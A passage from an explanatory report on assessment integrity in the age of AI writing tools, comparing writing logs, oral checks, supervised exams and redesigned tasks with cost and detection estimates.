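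Lodge and colleagues describe three approaches. A university can put a secure task in every course unit and require students to pass it. This is quick to introduce, but it depends on dozens of coordinators each running a secure task well. Alternatively, the university can plan fewer secure tasks across the whole degree, which takes far more coordination and suits a professional degree better than one where students choose most of their units. The third approach mixes the two. Lodge and colleagues warn that staff may fall back on timed exams because exams are familiar, which could narrow what students learn and worsen existing inequalities.

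In England, Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises the organisations that award school and college qualifications on what taking "all reasonable steps" against AI malpractice might mean.

### Drafts and writing logs

Hao explains that people who compose at a keyboard pause, type in bursts, and go back to revise, and that these patterns are largely missing or distorted when someone copies out a finished text. The studies Hao cites found that keystroke data can distinguish composing from copying. This method works best in supervised tests, where the tester controls the software.

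At home, students have more ways to fake the record. They can ask a chatbot for an outline, a clumsy first draft and two revisions, and type them in over several evenings. Ansari therefore treats drafts only as support for an oral or supervised check. Goldbach, whose company sells tools that document the writing process, argues that a series of drafts is the one thing a paraphrasing tool can't fake. A keystroke log is harder to fake than a set of drafts, but much more intrusive, because it records every hesitation and deleted sentence.

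Logs can also mislead staff about honest students who write by hand, dictate because of a disability or share a computer. Students should be free to offer a log in their defence, and the school shouldn't hold it against them if they have none.

### Oral questioning

A conversation about the essay tests whether the student understands it. A 15-minute conversation about each of the example university's 100,000 essays would take 25,000 staff hours, the work of about 15 full-time staff. At $40 an hour, that time would cost $1 million a year.

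The table shows how sampling changes this if AI wrote 5% of the essays. The last row uses the earlier detector, which catches 85% of AI-written essays and flags 1% of honest ones.

| Essays discussed | Talks a year | Staff hours | AI-written essays discussed | Honest essays discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| One per student, chosen at random | 10,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 9,500 |
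| A random 5% | 5,000 | 1,250 | 250 | 4,750 |
| Flagged essays only | 5,200 | 1,300 | 4,250 | 950 |

The detector flags 17 times as many AI-written essays as a random 5% sample would include, for about the same number of hours of staff time. That advantage disappears if students disguise their text. Karr and colleagues measured a miss rate of 96% or more on humanized text. At that rate, the university's detector would flag at most 200 of the 5,000 AI-written essays, fewer than the 250 in the random sample.

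Random selection also carries no accusation, and students can't avoid it by rewording their essays. If a school picked 5% of essays at random for discussion, a student who had AI write all ten of a year's essays would have a 40% chance of having to discuss at least one. If the school instead discussed one essay with every student each year, the chance would be 100%.

A poor performance in a talk with a randomly chosen student, however, is weak evidence of misconduct. Under the invented rates used earlier, 5% of honest students and 60% of those who used AI would be unable to explain their essay. If every student had one talk, that would be 475 honest students and 300 who used AI, so most of the poor performances would come from honest students. The same result is much stronger evidence after a flag, because far more of the flagged students used AI. A university that questions students at random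 should therefore use the talk as part of the mark or as a reason to look further.

A student can also have AI write the essay, then study it carefully enough to explain it well. The talk then confirms that the student learned the material, which may be enough for the course, but it doesn't show who wrote the essay.

Oral checks can also be unfair. Goldbach points out that they favour students who think fast and speak easily over those who think slowly and write well. Ansari says second-language writers may escape false flags but face new bias in how examiners judge their speech. The university can reduce these problems by planning questions in advance, asking everyone comparable ones, and letting students who can't fairly show their understanding aloud answer in writing under supervision.

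### Supervised writing

Supervision reduces the need to work out afterwards who wrote an essay, although students can still cheat in exam halls. It can also take less staff time than talking to every student. With one invigilator for every 30 students, two-hour sessions for all 100,000 essays would take about 6,700 staff hours. Supervising one assignment in ten would take about 670. Schools would also need rooms, computers and separate arrangements for students who need more time.

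Ansari recounts a study of one compulsory university course with 1,066 students over five years. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use AI, and 2.1% to 5.7% failed. In 2025 the course switched to a supervised exam with the same content, examiner and grading, and 18.4% failed. Some of the students who failed might have passed at home only because AI did the work. Others may have failed because of time pressure or nerves, and the researchers say other things changed at the same time.

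Many universities still leave their exams unsupervised. In 2024, 78% of the British universities that answered requests from the think tank Policy Exchange relied on remote online exams, and only 10% invigilated all of them online, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*. It would be easier to start by supervising these exams than research essays, which students can't reproduce in two hours.

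The objection to going further is that timed exams measure a narrower set of skills. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) considers such exams a poor test of what students can do. A student who never has to find sources, change their mind and rewrite an argument over several weeks misses much of what an essay teaches.

### Redesigned tasks

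Teachers can also change the assignment to make a chatbot's answer less useful, for example by asking students to analyse data they collected themselves. Ansari calls this friction, because it makes cheating harder only until AI models improve. Supervised or oral checks provide what Ansari calls assurance, because they depend much less on chatbots' current limits.

Ansari's example starts with an assignment to describe the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of social learning in 500 words, which any chatbot can do. Asking students to apply the theory to an unfamiliar case makes the task harder to hand to AI, but AI can still draft a plausible answer. Asking them to correct an AI-written account of the theory tests a different skill, but AI can help with that too. Only the version that ends with a short oral defence checks what the student understands. Ansari notes that most of these proposed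 designs lack trials showing that they make assessment more valid.

The University of Bath has adopted a "two lane model". Students do some assessments in closed conditions without AI, and staff design the others on the assumption that students will use it. The second lane has no AI ban to enforce with a detector, but students may learn less. In a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Türkiye, unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised marks in maths practice by 48% but lowered them by about 17% in an exam without it. Students who used a version set up as a tutor did even better in the practice sessions and showed no such drop in the exam.

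According to Ansari, Guy Curtis, an Australian researcher on academic integrity, objects that two lanes are too few. Many teachers want to allow some help and forbid the rest, and Curtis would enforce that middle lane with several kinds of evidence, including imperfect detectors. Ansari replies that a limit on help in unsupervised work can be enforced only with an oral or supervised check. The test results support Ansari on this point, because a detector's flag can't show whether a student stayed within the limit.
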